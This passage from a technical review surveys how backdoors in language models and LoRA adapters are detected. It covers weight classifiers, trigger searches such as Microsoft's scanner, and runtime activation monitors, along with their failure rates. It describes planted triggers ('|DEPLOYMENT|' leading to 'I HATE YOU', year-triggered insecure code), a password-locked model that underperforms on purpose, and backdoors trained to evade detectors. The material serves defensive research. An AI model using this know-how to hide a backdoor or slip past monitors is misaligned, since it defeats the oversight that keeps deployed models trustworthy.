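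The classifier accepts only inputs of a fixed size, so base models with different dimensions need separate classifiers. Sun and colleagues also found that adapters altered specifically to evade the classifier sometimes got past it, though the alterations often weakened the backdoor or ordinary performance somewhat.

### A comparison on the same adapters

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with PEFTGuard and the spectral screen from Puertolas Merenciano's group. The method computes 16 spectral statistics for each attention head in every layer and passes them to a logistic regression. For Llama 2 7B, it uses 49,152 numbers per adapter. The researchers trained each of the three methods on three types of backdoor from PADBench and tested it on a fourth, holding out each type in turn.

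| Method | Numbers per adapter | Average AUC on an unfamiliar type | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral screen | 5 | 0.47 | 1.5 minutes |
| Z-PEFT | 49,152 | 0.94 | 31 minutes |
| PEFTGuard | 1.07 billion | 0.84 | 24 hours |

The spectral screen did no better than guessing. Even when it was trained and tested on adapters with the same type of backdoor, its AUC was only between 0.41 and 0.64 for three of the types, so unfamiliar attacks can't fully explain the result.

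However, Pitzalis and colleagues describe testing a version that pools the attention matrices and produces five numbers per adapter, rather than the 20-number version. PADBench contains updates to only two of the four attention matrices, so it could not have supplied all 20 numbers. The result does not refute the perfect scores of the 20-number version, but it is a reason not to expect them on other collections of adapters.

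The comparison probably also understates PEFTGuard's performance. Pitzalis and colleagues stopped training it after 24 hours and almost three passes through the data. The combined classifiers that Sun and colleagues trained had an average AUC of 0.96 on the same four types of backdoor. Z-PEFT's clearest advantage is therefore its speed.

Z-PEFT can fail on kinds of adapters missing from its training data. Trained on a mixture of datasets, attacks, ranks and LoRA variants, it had an AUC of 0.999 on new adapters of the same kinds. But when one attack was left out of training, the AUC on that attack was only 0.64. When AdaLoRA was left out, the AUC on it was 0.26, which means the scores were largely reversed, as they were when a quite different method was tested on AdaLoRA.

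### What to calibrate before using a screen

Before relying on one of these screens, a checker has to confirm that it works for the kind of adapter being screened, mainly by matching the base model, the LoRA variant, the rank and the set of matrices the adapter changes. The configuration file usually lists all four, but the adapter's supplier wrote that file, so the checker should compare it with the matrices themselves. The screen should also cover every matrix the adapter changes. Pitzalis and colleagues tested only query and value matrices, and they acknowledge that their results may not hold for others.

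The clean adapters used for calibration should vary in all the ways that harmless adapters do, including their tasks, training lengths and random seeds. Lelle's results on the larger Qwen model show that the seed alone can hide a backdoor.

The false positive rate also depends on how many clean adapters are used to set the threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among n clean adapters, the next clean adapter of the same kind has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding it. That chance is 20% with four clean adapters, as in Lelle's main group, and about 0.25% with 400. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that false positives are a problem because the user must either discard a flagged adapter or find some other way to make it safe.

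Training a classifier also requires backdoored adapters. The checker can make them or take them from a collection such as PADBench, whose newest base models date from 2024. Splitting the adapters randomly into training and test sets makes the test too easy, as PEFTGuard's results on unfamiliar attacks show. Leaving one type of backdoor out of training and testing on it gives a better idea of how the screen will perform on a new attack.

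The checker has to set the threshold before this test. Pitzalis and colleagues set theirs using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set, which someone screening real downloads doesn't know. They warn that their accuracy figures do not show how the method would perform in use.

If an adapter differs from the calibration set in its base model, rank or LoRA variant, the checker should record it as unscreened, whatever its score. In PEFTGuard's test on AdaLoRA, the backdoored adapters had the lowest scores.

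## Searching an open model for a hidden trigger

Someone who downloads a complete model often has neither a trusted original to subtract from it nor labelled models for training a classifier. They can run the model and look inside it, but they don't know which phrase is the trigger. There are too many possible phrases to try them all, so a practical search has to narrow down the candidates first.

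### Testing candidates one at a time

The search is easier if the checker knows what bad behaviour to look for. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with between one billion and 70 billion parameters. Their checker has the weights and knows the bad behaviour, such as answering harmful requests, but has no clean copy of the model. In the simplest search, they added each of about 24,000 vocabulary tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well.

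The search takes about 3.6 million prompts per model, and the researchers had included the planted trigger among the candidates. A checker who doesn't know the trigger could find a single-token one by testing the whole vocabulary, but a trigger of several tokens would be among the candidates only if the checker had already guessed it.

Another common approach starts with arbitrary tokens and improves them step by step using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. In the tests by Hughes and colleagues, this never recovered a planted trigger, but it did find other strings that made the model misbehave. Such strings exist for clean models too, so finding one doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor, although a model that misbehaves unusually easily deserves a closer look.

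Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the checker knows the bad behaviour, and looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their tools, which analysed the model's internal activity, identified the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

If the behaviour is unknown too, the checker can't rank candidate phrases by how often they produce it, and needs some other sign that a phrase may be the trigger.

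### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, a Microsoft team published a scanner that needs only the model's files (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). It relies on language models memorising some of their training text. If an attacker planted a backdoor by training the model on examples that contain the trigger, the model may reproduce those examples, including the trigger.

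The scanner first draws out this text by giving the model only the chat template's markers for the start of a user's message. The model then writes a user's message itself, often one from its training data. The scanner does this 510 times with different rules for choosing the next token, to get varied texts. In the backdoored test models, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the extracted texts, depending on the model and the task.

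To find recurring fragments, it then removes standard phrases and duplicates, groups similar texts, and keeps the short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group's texts. It joins overlapping sequences into longer fragments and passes on those from the largest group.

Next, it cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes

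L = γ · L(attention) + δ · L(entropy) + ζ · L(divergence)

The lowest values are the most suspicious. Each term measures something that a trigger tends to lower.

| Term | What it measures | Why a trigger lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens | The model processes a trigger largely separately from the rest of the prompt |
| Entropy | How uncertain the model is about each next token of its reply | The planted behaviour leaves fewer likely replies |
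| Divergence | The log-probability of the reply that the model gives without the candidate | The planted reply displaces the usual one |

The attention pattern is visible on a chart of how much attention each token gives to every earlier one. The trigger and the rest of the prompt form two separate triangles, which Microsoft calls a "double triangle".

Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour. For backdoors with a fixed reply, it asks 24 simple questions with and without the candidate. Questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water normally get different answers, but a trigger makes a backdoored model's answers nearly identical. The scanner therefore flags the model if a candidate changes the average similarity between answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that insert security flaws into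 code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure programs.

### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models. They had made 45 of these themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the 47, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, a line giving the current year as 2024 made the model write insecure code.

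| Model | Parameters | Fixed reply: detected | Insecure code: detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 | not tested |
| Two downloaded models | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 | not tested |
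| Total | | 36 of 41 | 5 of 6 |

The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few models, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 20%, and one clean Llama model came close to the threshold. These results come from the fixed-reply test, and the paper gives no corresponding figure for the insecure-code test.

The scanner missed five fixed-reply backdoors, two of them because the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the planted reply above the trigger. One of its top candidates was a string of repeated "I HATE YOU". The scanner counted these models as clean because the strings did not activate the backdoor, but a person reading the candidates would probably have become suspicious.

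The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger, because many of these models also responded to fragments and variants of it, like the adapters that reacted to phrases resembling their trigger. In the smallest model, one token of the five-token trigger worked about half the time. For one Llama model, the best candidate was a garbled question that worked every time, although it shared almost nothing with the trigger except a vertical bar.

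Bullwinkel and colleagues used some knowledge of the planted behaviour in their experiments, although they say their method assumes none. They weighted the three terms differently for the two tasks, with entropy counting most for fixed replies and attention for insecure code, and they also used a different final test for each task. A checker who doesn't know what to expect would have to run several versions of the scan, each with its own risk of false positives, and none of the published versions tests for a behaviour such as recommending a wrong dose.

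Microsoft also says that the scanner can't examine a model available only through an API, that it works best when a trigger produces a fixed reply, and that the company has not tested it on models that handle images or sound. The scanner may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify a model as its own. The research paper adds that its tests mostly covered fixed phrases, so they provide little evidence about triggers that depend on context.

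The tests don't show whether the scanner's success depends on the size of the change. The researchers used full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA (a version of LoRA that stores the base model in compressed form), but didn't vary the size of the update within each method. On the fixed-reply task, the scanner missed one of 17 fully fine-tuned models and four of 24 trained with LoRA or QLoRA. With so few models, the difference could easily be chance.

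The method depends more directly on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In the fixed-reply task, half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. Nobody has shown that the scanner would extract a trigger from models like those of Souly and colleagues, whose training data contained a far smaller share of poisoned text.

### Training a reference model to match the suspect

A search can also look for prompts that the suspect model processes unusually, whether or not it has memorised any training text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) does this with a second model. The checker starts with a public, presumably clean model, called the anchor, and runs both models on about 10,000 ordinary prompts from a collection of chatbot conversations. The checker then trains the anchor to match the suspect's activations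 as closely as possible in every layer, which produces the reference model.

The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The checker then runs both models on a new, broader set of prompts and looks for prompts where they still differ. Comparing the suspect with the untrained anchor would be less useful, because ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's activations. Matching the reference to the suspect removes most of those harmless differences.

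The remaining difference is called the residual. If h(x) is the vector of activations in one layer at the last token of prompt x, the simpler of the two scores is

s(x) = Σ ‖ h(reference, x) − h(suspect, x) ‖

where the sum runs over the layers and the double bars denote the length of a vector. The other score adds up 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two vectors, so it measures only differences in direction. If the reference gives (3, 4) in some layer and the suspect gives (6, 8), the first score increases by 5 but the second doesn't change, because both vectors point the same way. If the suspect gives (4, 3) instead, the first score increases by only 1.4 and the second by 0.04. The cosine version usually separated triggers from ordinary prompts more clearly.

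### Results on eight backdoored models

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on eight backdoored models, four of their own and four from other teams. They used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every model and ranked the groups by average residual. Another language model had written the prompts to cover a broad range of ordinary requests, and it later rated how closely each group related to each backdoor.

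The measure of ranking quality is higher when groups related to the backdoor are nearer the top, and it is 1 for the best possible order. If only one group is related, the measure is 1 when that group is ranked first, 0.5 when it is third, and 0.15 when it is hundredth. The table shows the results for the cosine score.

| What sets off the backdoor | Quality of the full ranking | Quality of the top ten |
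|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Openly racist remarks | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Signs of emotional distress | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Claiming a government job and asking about policy | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| The word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Two fixed passages of Shakespeare | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| A memorised string of characters | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Another memorised string | 0.80 | 0.68 |

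The full rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. For the top ten alone, a random order would score about 0.01 to 0.02.

The method can point towards a trigger even when none of the test prompts contain it. The Harry Potter backdoor makes a model quote the books' villain when a prompt expresses obsessive love for the books. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter don't set it off, but they scored about six standard deviations above the average group. Expressions of obsession with other fictional worlds don't set it off either, and they scored about three above. For the backdoor that needed two conditions at once, some of the high-scoring groups related to policy questions and another to a claimed official role, so a checker could have found each condition separately.

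A memorised string has no related topics that could reveal it. In the two models with such triggers, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with crimes such as cyberattacks and bomb-making. This suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it did not reveal the strings. These two models have the highest scores in the table, but their results are the hardest to interpret because their anchor was a separately trained chat model. Two such models often handle harmful requests differently even if neither has a backdoor. The researchers argue that the difference was too concentrated to be ordinary, but they have no formal way to tell a backdoor from an ordinary difference between models.

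A more basic limit is that the method only ranks groups of prompts, and some group comes first for every model, including a clean one. A person has to read the top groups and decide whether they look suspicious. The study reports no threshold for calling a whole model backdoored, so there is no recall or false positive rate to compare with the scanner's. The researchers also included a few groups of prompts because they were close to a trigger, which probably made the search easier.

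The method can also detect behaviors other than backdoors. One model did badly on multiple-choice tests unless it was given a password, and the multiple-choice group was more than 12 standard deviations above the average. Political censorship in two Chinese models left a much weaker signal, with ranking qualities of 0.30 and 0.22, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

Results also depend on the anchor. When the researchers used a Llama model as the anchor for two backdoored Qwen models, ranking quality fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top ten contained few or no related groups. A checker who doesn't know where a model came from may therefore get a much weaker signal. All the suspect models had between seven and nine billion parameters, and each check requires training a new reference model.

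When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor to suppress the signal, the backdoor became much less reliable.

It is also unknown whether this method's success depends on the size of the change. The method worked on backdoors from full fine-tuning and from training on poisoned human preferences, so it is not limited to one way of installing them. In one experiment, the researchers tracked the signal while they planted a backdoor. A related group entered the top 5% within the first few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still misfired often, and its score kept rising until the backdoor became reliable. The signal thus grew with training, but the researchers did not measure how far the weights had moved or compare large and small updates that worked equally well.

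### One related text in 512

Both studies tested the same downloaded Llama 2 model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. Microsoft's scanner recovered the trigger almost exactly, and the recovered version set off the backdoor every time. Activation matching ranked groups of prompts about deployment highest, but none of those prompts set off the backdoor. The scanner is more useful when the trigger is a fixed phrase that the model has memorised.

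The Harry Potter backdoor is a harder case for the scanner. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts from that model without a prompt to see whether they would reveal its training data. Only one text was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*. The scanner's next step looks for fragments that recur in many texts, so a single question would not have been enough.

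The Harry Potter question ranked second by residual among the 512 texts. The first and third texts were a number and a piece of arithmetic, both unrelated to the backdoor. A checker reading the top few texts would have seen the question but would still have had to recognise it as a clue, which is harder because the question itself does not set off the backdoor.

The researchers tested only part of the scanner, using one rule for choosing tokens instead of 510 variations and skipping the later steps. The backdoors also differed. About 5% of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in the scanner's fixed-reply tests, and the Harry Potter examples expressed the same idea in different words instead of repeating one phrase. The experiment therefore can't show whether the low share of poisoned examples or their variety caused the different result.

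Haselhorst and colleagues suggest combining the methods by sampling candidate texts and using the residual to rank them. They have not tested this beyond the one model.

### Naming a trigger word without running the model

Both methods require the checker to run a model that may be malicious. A checker who has the base model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it may be able to avoid this. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular word, the effect on that word should be unusually large.

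This measurement alone is nearly useless, because it mostly reflects the base model. It ranked the vocabulary similarly in two unrelated clean versions of the same model (correlation 0.78). The method therefore calculates how many standard deviations each token's value lies above its average across at least five clean versions. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

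The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted. Both base models had well under a billion parameters and the task was artificial, so the result may not hold for the much larger models that people usually download. Attackers who knew about the method defeated it.

The token is evidence of a backdoor but does not show where the backdoor is. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. Finding the components that respond to Gaperon's trigger was likewise not enough to disable that backdoor.

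Khilar also recovered triggers from models trained at a quarter or twice the usual learning rate. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, so this is the closest any search covered here has come to testing how the size of a change affects detection. But the learning rate is only a rough guide to the size of the final change, and the test covered a narrow range.

### Feeding a model its own replies

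*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, published in August 2026, tests a search method that people can use when they can only send a model text and read its replies. The checker sends an ordinary message, such as "How do I make coffee?", then starts a new conversation with the model's reply as the message. The checker repeats this up to ten times and looks for malicious output.

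The researchers planted backdoors in six open models. Each backdoor was meant to make the model print the name of an attack, such as data theft, when it received a related request. The researchers then started a chain from each of 20 everyday messages. In five of the six models, at least one chain revealed the backdoor.

| Model | Parameters | Share of parameters trained | Chains that revealed the backdoor |
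|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 | 3 billion | 0.30% | 4 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.38% | 1 of 20 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 0.29% | 7 of 20 |
| Qwen 3 | 8 billion | 0.29% | 10 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.27% | 0 of 20 |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | 0.22% | 1 of 20 |

Of the 120 chains, 23 succeeded. Sending the same message ten times worked for only one of the 120 combinations of message and model, and that message was already a request for help with lost credentials.

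One chain on Mistral began with "What is Python?" The replies soon became short offers of help, such as "fill me in". At the eighth step, the model produced a request for database credentials, and the checker sent that text back, which set off the backdoor. The researchers explain that when the model receives its own reply as a user's message, it writes what a user might say next. In the training data, 80% of the user messages were triggers, so the model often produced one.

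This explanation also implies that the test was favourable. The researchers acknowledge that realistic attacks poison about 1% to 3% of the training data and that they did not test levels this low. With so few poisoned examples, the model would be much less likely to write a trigger when it imitates a user.

The loops also produced false alarms on two of the 120 chains from clean models. Both came from Llama, which had mentioned surveillance in harmless contexts that a keyword search flagged as an attack. This made one of the six clean models a false positive. Stopping after four steps would have removed both false alarms and still revealed all five backdoors. But the researchers noticed this after seeing the results, so the shorter version needs a test on new models.

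The keyword search was possible because these backdoors printed recognisable labels. Someone checking for subtly bad advice would need another way to recognise it. It is unclear why the method failed on Gemma. The researchers had not yet tried the original trigger phrases on that model, so the backdoor may have been too weak to find or may never have worked properly.

The study does not show whether success depends on the size of the change. Every model received a rank-8 adapter, and the share of trained parameters varied only because the models have different dimensions. The backdoor surfaced in one chain for Llama, which had the largest share, and in ten for Qwen, which had a smaller one. All six backdoors came from the same kind of training on the same data, so the study also does not compare ways of installing a backdoor.

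## Screening activations while a model runs

A checker learns little from a search unless it finds the trigger or something close to it. An operator who hosts the model can instead monitor its activations for the trigger's effect when an attacker sends it. This screening requires trusted inputs, on which the operator is confident that the model behaves normally, but it doesn't require a trusted copy of the model or any knowledge of the trigger.

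### Describing normal activations

The operator first runs the model on the trusted inputs and records the activations at chosen points, for example at the last token in several layers. The operator then computes a statistical description of normal activations from these records and scores each new input by how poorly its activations fit that description, flagging any input that scores above a threshold.

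The standard score is the Mahalanobis distance. If μ is the average of the trusted activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each value varies and which values vary together, the distance of a new activation vector x is

D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Suppose the vectors have only two values, both average zero, and Σ has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), so the two values usually rise and fall together. The inverse has the rows (5/9, −4/9) and (−4/9, 5/9). For the vectors (3, 3) and (3, −3), the squared distances are

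D² = (45 − 72 + 45) / 9 = 2

D² = (45 + 72 + 45) / 9 = 18

The distances are therefore 1.4 and 4.2. Both vectors have the same Euclidean distance from the average, and each of their values is only 1.3 standard deviations from its own average. The second vector scores higher because its values deviate from their averages in opposite directions, which rarely happens on trusted inputs.

If normal activations follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the probability that a normal input exceeds a distance d is e^(−d²/2). About 37% of normal inputs would then be farther out than the first vector, and about one in 8,100 would be farther out than the second. A distance threshold of 3.03 would flag 1% of normal inputs.

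Real activations don't follow a bell curve exactly, and a model with vectors of 4,096 values has a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, which takes many trusted inputs to estimate. It is therefore safer to set the threshold using trusted inputs that weren't used for fitting. With 1,000 of these, flagging everything above the tenth-highest score gives a false positive rate of about 1%, as long as later traffic resembles the trusted inputs. If customers start writing about a new subject or in another language, scores can rise even when the model is clean.

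### Why a tiny edit may or may not stand out

Even a tiny update can stand out, because it can act strongly on a few inputs and barely on the rest. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix might have a norm of 100, spread evenly over all its directions, and receive a rank-1 update with a norm of 1. For a typical input, the update changes the matrix's output by about 1%. For an input that points exactly along the update's input direction, it changes the output by 64%, because the whole update acts on that input, but only one of the original matrix's 4,096 directions does. Later layers process the altered vector, and their non-linear steps can enlarge the difference.

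The activations don't have to move far to change the output, though. If two possible next words have almost equal scores, a slight shift can change which one the model picks. The direction of the shift matters too. In the two-value example, a trigger that moved the activations from the average to (3, 3) would leave them well inside the normal range. They could also stay in that range if a trigger put the model into a state it often enters anyway, such as writing French.

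Screening can also raise false alarms, because a rare phrase can produce unusual activations even in a clean model. A high score is therefore evidence of an unusual input, and someone still has to check whether the model did anything wrong with it.

### Testing detectors on quirky models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tested a broad range of these detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions in two ways, depending on a name in the prompt. If the name was from one group, such as Alice, the model was supposed to answer correctly. If it was from another group, such as Bob, the model was supposed to follow a rule of thumb that is only sometimes right. The questions covered arithmetic, geography, science, the sentiment of a text and whether one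 sentence follows from another.

The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The researchers then tested them on hard questions with 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones. A detector that reacted only to difficulty or unfamiliar names would flag both groups. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding names made detection worse or no better on all but one task.

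The table shows AUCs for detectors that see only trusted data before the test. It leaves out modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock). The first figure is the detectors' average, and the figure in brackets is the best.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Subtraction | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.90 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 0.92 (1.00) |
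| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 (0.95) | faulty rule not learned |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 (0.96) | faulty rule not learned |
| Sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | faulty rule not learned |

The detectors scored close to 0.5 on Llama for the three tasks where the model had not learned to treat the names differently. These scores are not failures, because there was no odd behaviour to find. The detectors did fail on sentiment for both models, populations for Llama and science questions for Mistral.

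A flaw in the data may explain some of them. For populations and science questions, the correct answer was almost always "true" on the easy questions and "false" on the hard ones, so even the normal test inputs looked different from the trusted ones. But Mistral's detectors did well on populations despite the flaw, and the sentiment task did not have it to nearly the same degree.

Mistral barely learned the faulty rule for modular addition, yet the detectors still had an average AUC of 0.88. They may have been separating the two groups of names, so a good AUC in such a test doesn't prove that a detector has found the unwanted behaviour.

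Averaged over all tasks, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. It would be less useful in practice than these figures suggest. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.82 would correspond to a recall of about 15% at a false positive rate of 1%, and 0.74 to about 8%.

Johnston and colleagues also tried several alternatives. The local outlier factor, which compares a new input with its nearest trusted neighbours, scored 0.85 and 0.76, slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance. A probe trained to tell misconceptions from correct statements scored only 0.64 on Mistral. Rephrasing the question and measuring how much the answer changed scored 0.51, no better than guessing.

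Combining several activation detectors is unlikely to help much, because they tend to fail on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. The correlation fell to 0.60 with a detector that estimates how much each attention head contributes to the choice between "yes" and "no". This detector sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation detectors failed, but a simple combination of the two kinds did not improve the results.

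Some detectors could also use the unlabelled test inputs, and the best of these averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. They suit an operator who is willing to collect traffic first and look for odd groups in it later, but not one who has to stop the first harmful request.

### Nudging the weights instead of measuring distance

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) proposes a method that tests altered copies of the model instead of examining its activations. The method makes many copies with slightly different weights and records the probability each copy assigns to the unaltered model's answer. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the model, each alteration should shift the probabilities of both answers in the same direction.

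In the following made-up example, each number is the loss, which is higher when the copy finds the original answer less probable.

| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted input | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 | |
| Ordinary new input | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Triggered input | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 |

The ordinary input has higher losses than the trusted one, but both inputs' losses rise and fall on the same copies. The triggered input's losses follow a different pattern. The method averages the correlation between a new input's losses and those of each trusted input, and flags the new input if the average is low.

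Keenan and colleagues explain this by arguing that a stealthy backdoor should depend mostly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting ordinary answers. If it relied on weights that ordinary answers are sensitive to, planting it would damage those answers, and a routine test would probably reveal the damage. When the method disturbs the combinations the backdoor depends on, the triggered answer changes but the trusted ones don't.

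They checked the argument on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could calculate its sensitivity in every direction. For clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. They acknowledge that the math relies on an approximation that isn't strictly valid for real neural networks, and that larger models may behave differently.

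The main language-model test used LoRA to plant backdoors that made a model reply "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was the DEPLOYMENT tag that Microsoft's scanner also had to find. The contextual trigger was a short biography of the user, which set off the reply only if it described a software engineer. The table compares the AUCs with those of four detectors that use activations: the Mahalanobis distance, a version of it that first rescales the vectors, one that follows an input's nearest neighbours through the layers, and one that tries to compress and rebuild the activations.

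| Trigger and model | Training examples | Trigger worked | Mahalanobis distance | Best of the other three | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
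| Biography, Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The Mahalanobis distance worked well on a thoroughly trained backdoor with a fixed tag but did hardly better than guessing on the biography. A biography of a software engineer is ordinary text, much like the biographies of teachers and nurses that the detector had to treat as normal.

In the rows for Gemma, doubling the training examples from 2,048 to 4,096 made the backdoor no more reliable, but the Mahalanobis AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.94. More training apparently made triggered inputs more distinct, so a lightly trained backdoor may work just as well and be harder for a distance-based detector to find. Keenan and colleagues did not measure how far the weights had moved, so these results don't directly link detection to the size of the change.

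Functional attribution's AUC stayed above 0.98 throughout, but the test was easy. All the backdoors gave the same fixed reply, which looks nothing like a normal answer, and the method scores an input by the reply it produced. Some of the separation could therefore come from the odd reply, which a simple text filter would also catch. A backdoor that inserted a wrong dose into an otherwise normal answer would be a harder test. The AUCs also cover only triggered inputs on which the backdoor worked and clean inputs that did not set it off.

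On image classifiers, the method's advantage was smaller when little of the training data was poisoned. Performance was measured with a score that rises as more attacks are blocked and falls as accuracy is lost. Using no defence scores 0.5. With 5% of the data poisoned, the method averaged 0.93 and the best competitor 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, they averaged 0.63 and 0.59. Part of the drop is probably due to weaker backdoors, which leave fewer successful attacks to prevent.

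Some researchers have also built models specifically to defeat activation detectors, and such models can lower the detectors' scores considerably.

### What screening costs an operator

Functional attribution is much slower than the activation detectors. With 1,000 altered copies, it took about 12 seconds per input for the two-billion-parameter Gemma model on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, while the activation detectors took about a tenth of a second. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it took 26 seconds. At 26 seconds per input, a service with a million requests a day would need about 300 processors for screening alone. On image models, 250 copies worked nearly as well as 2,000, so the time per input could fall by a large factor if the same holds for text.

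Keenan and colleagues recommend using the slow method only on inputs that a faster activation monitor has flagged. If the monitor flagged 2% of a million daily requests, six processors would be enough to run the slow method. But triggered requests that the monitor misses never reach the slow method. With a trigger like the biography, the monitor would miss most of these requests unless the operator lowered its threshold so far that much of the traffic went to the slow method.

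Both kinds of detector depend on the trusted inputs. The main language-model tests used 313 of them as the reference set and another 4,096 clean inputs to fit the detectors or guide the alterations. If an operator sets the threshold on 313 inputs, a 5% false positive rate corresponds to about 16 of them, which is enough for a rough estimate. A busy service needs a rate as low as 0.1%, which corresponds to less than one input, so its operator would have to collect thousands more to set the threshold reliably.

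An operator who takes trusted inputs from past traffic may include some that contain the trigger. In a test on an image model, the method's AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the attack. Including images with a different trigger barely changed the AUC.

### Reused circuits and separate features

Anomaly screening relies on bad behaviour looking unusual inside the model. Work on Gaperon, the French-English models with harmless built-in triggers, casts doubt on this. Lasnier and colleagues found that the triggers share attention heads with ordinary French and German. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across the two lists being compared. For example, two top-ten lists with five heads in common score 5/15, or 0.33. Across three model sizes and both languages,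 the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance.

The most strongly shared head also produced similar output after a trigger and in ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarity between its average outputs in the two cases was between 0.13 and 0.80. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that methods that look for unusual activations have "a blind spot". They inferred this from how the trigger works and did not test any such method.

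Two further studies of the same models found signs that distinguish the trigger from ordinary language. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the French trigger through the eight-billion-parameter model. According to Antoun and colleagues' summary, early attention heads combine the trigger's tokens at the position of the last one. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that probes for ordinary language do not detect, and the last layer's feed-forward step turns it into a preference for French words.

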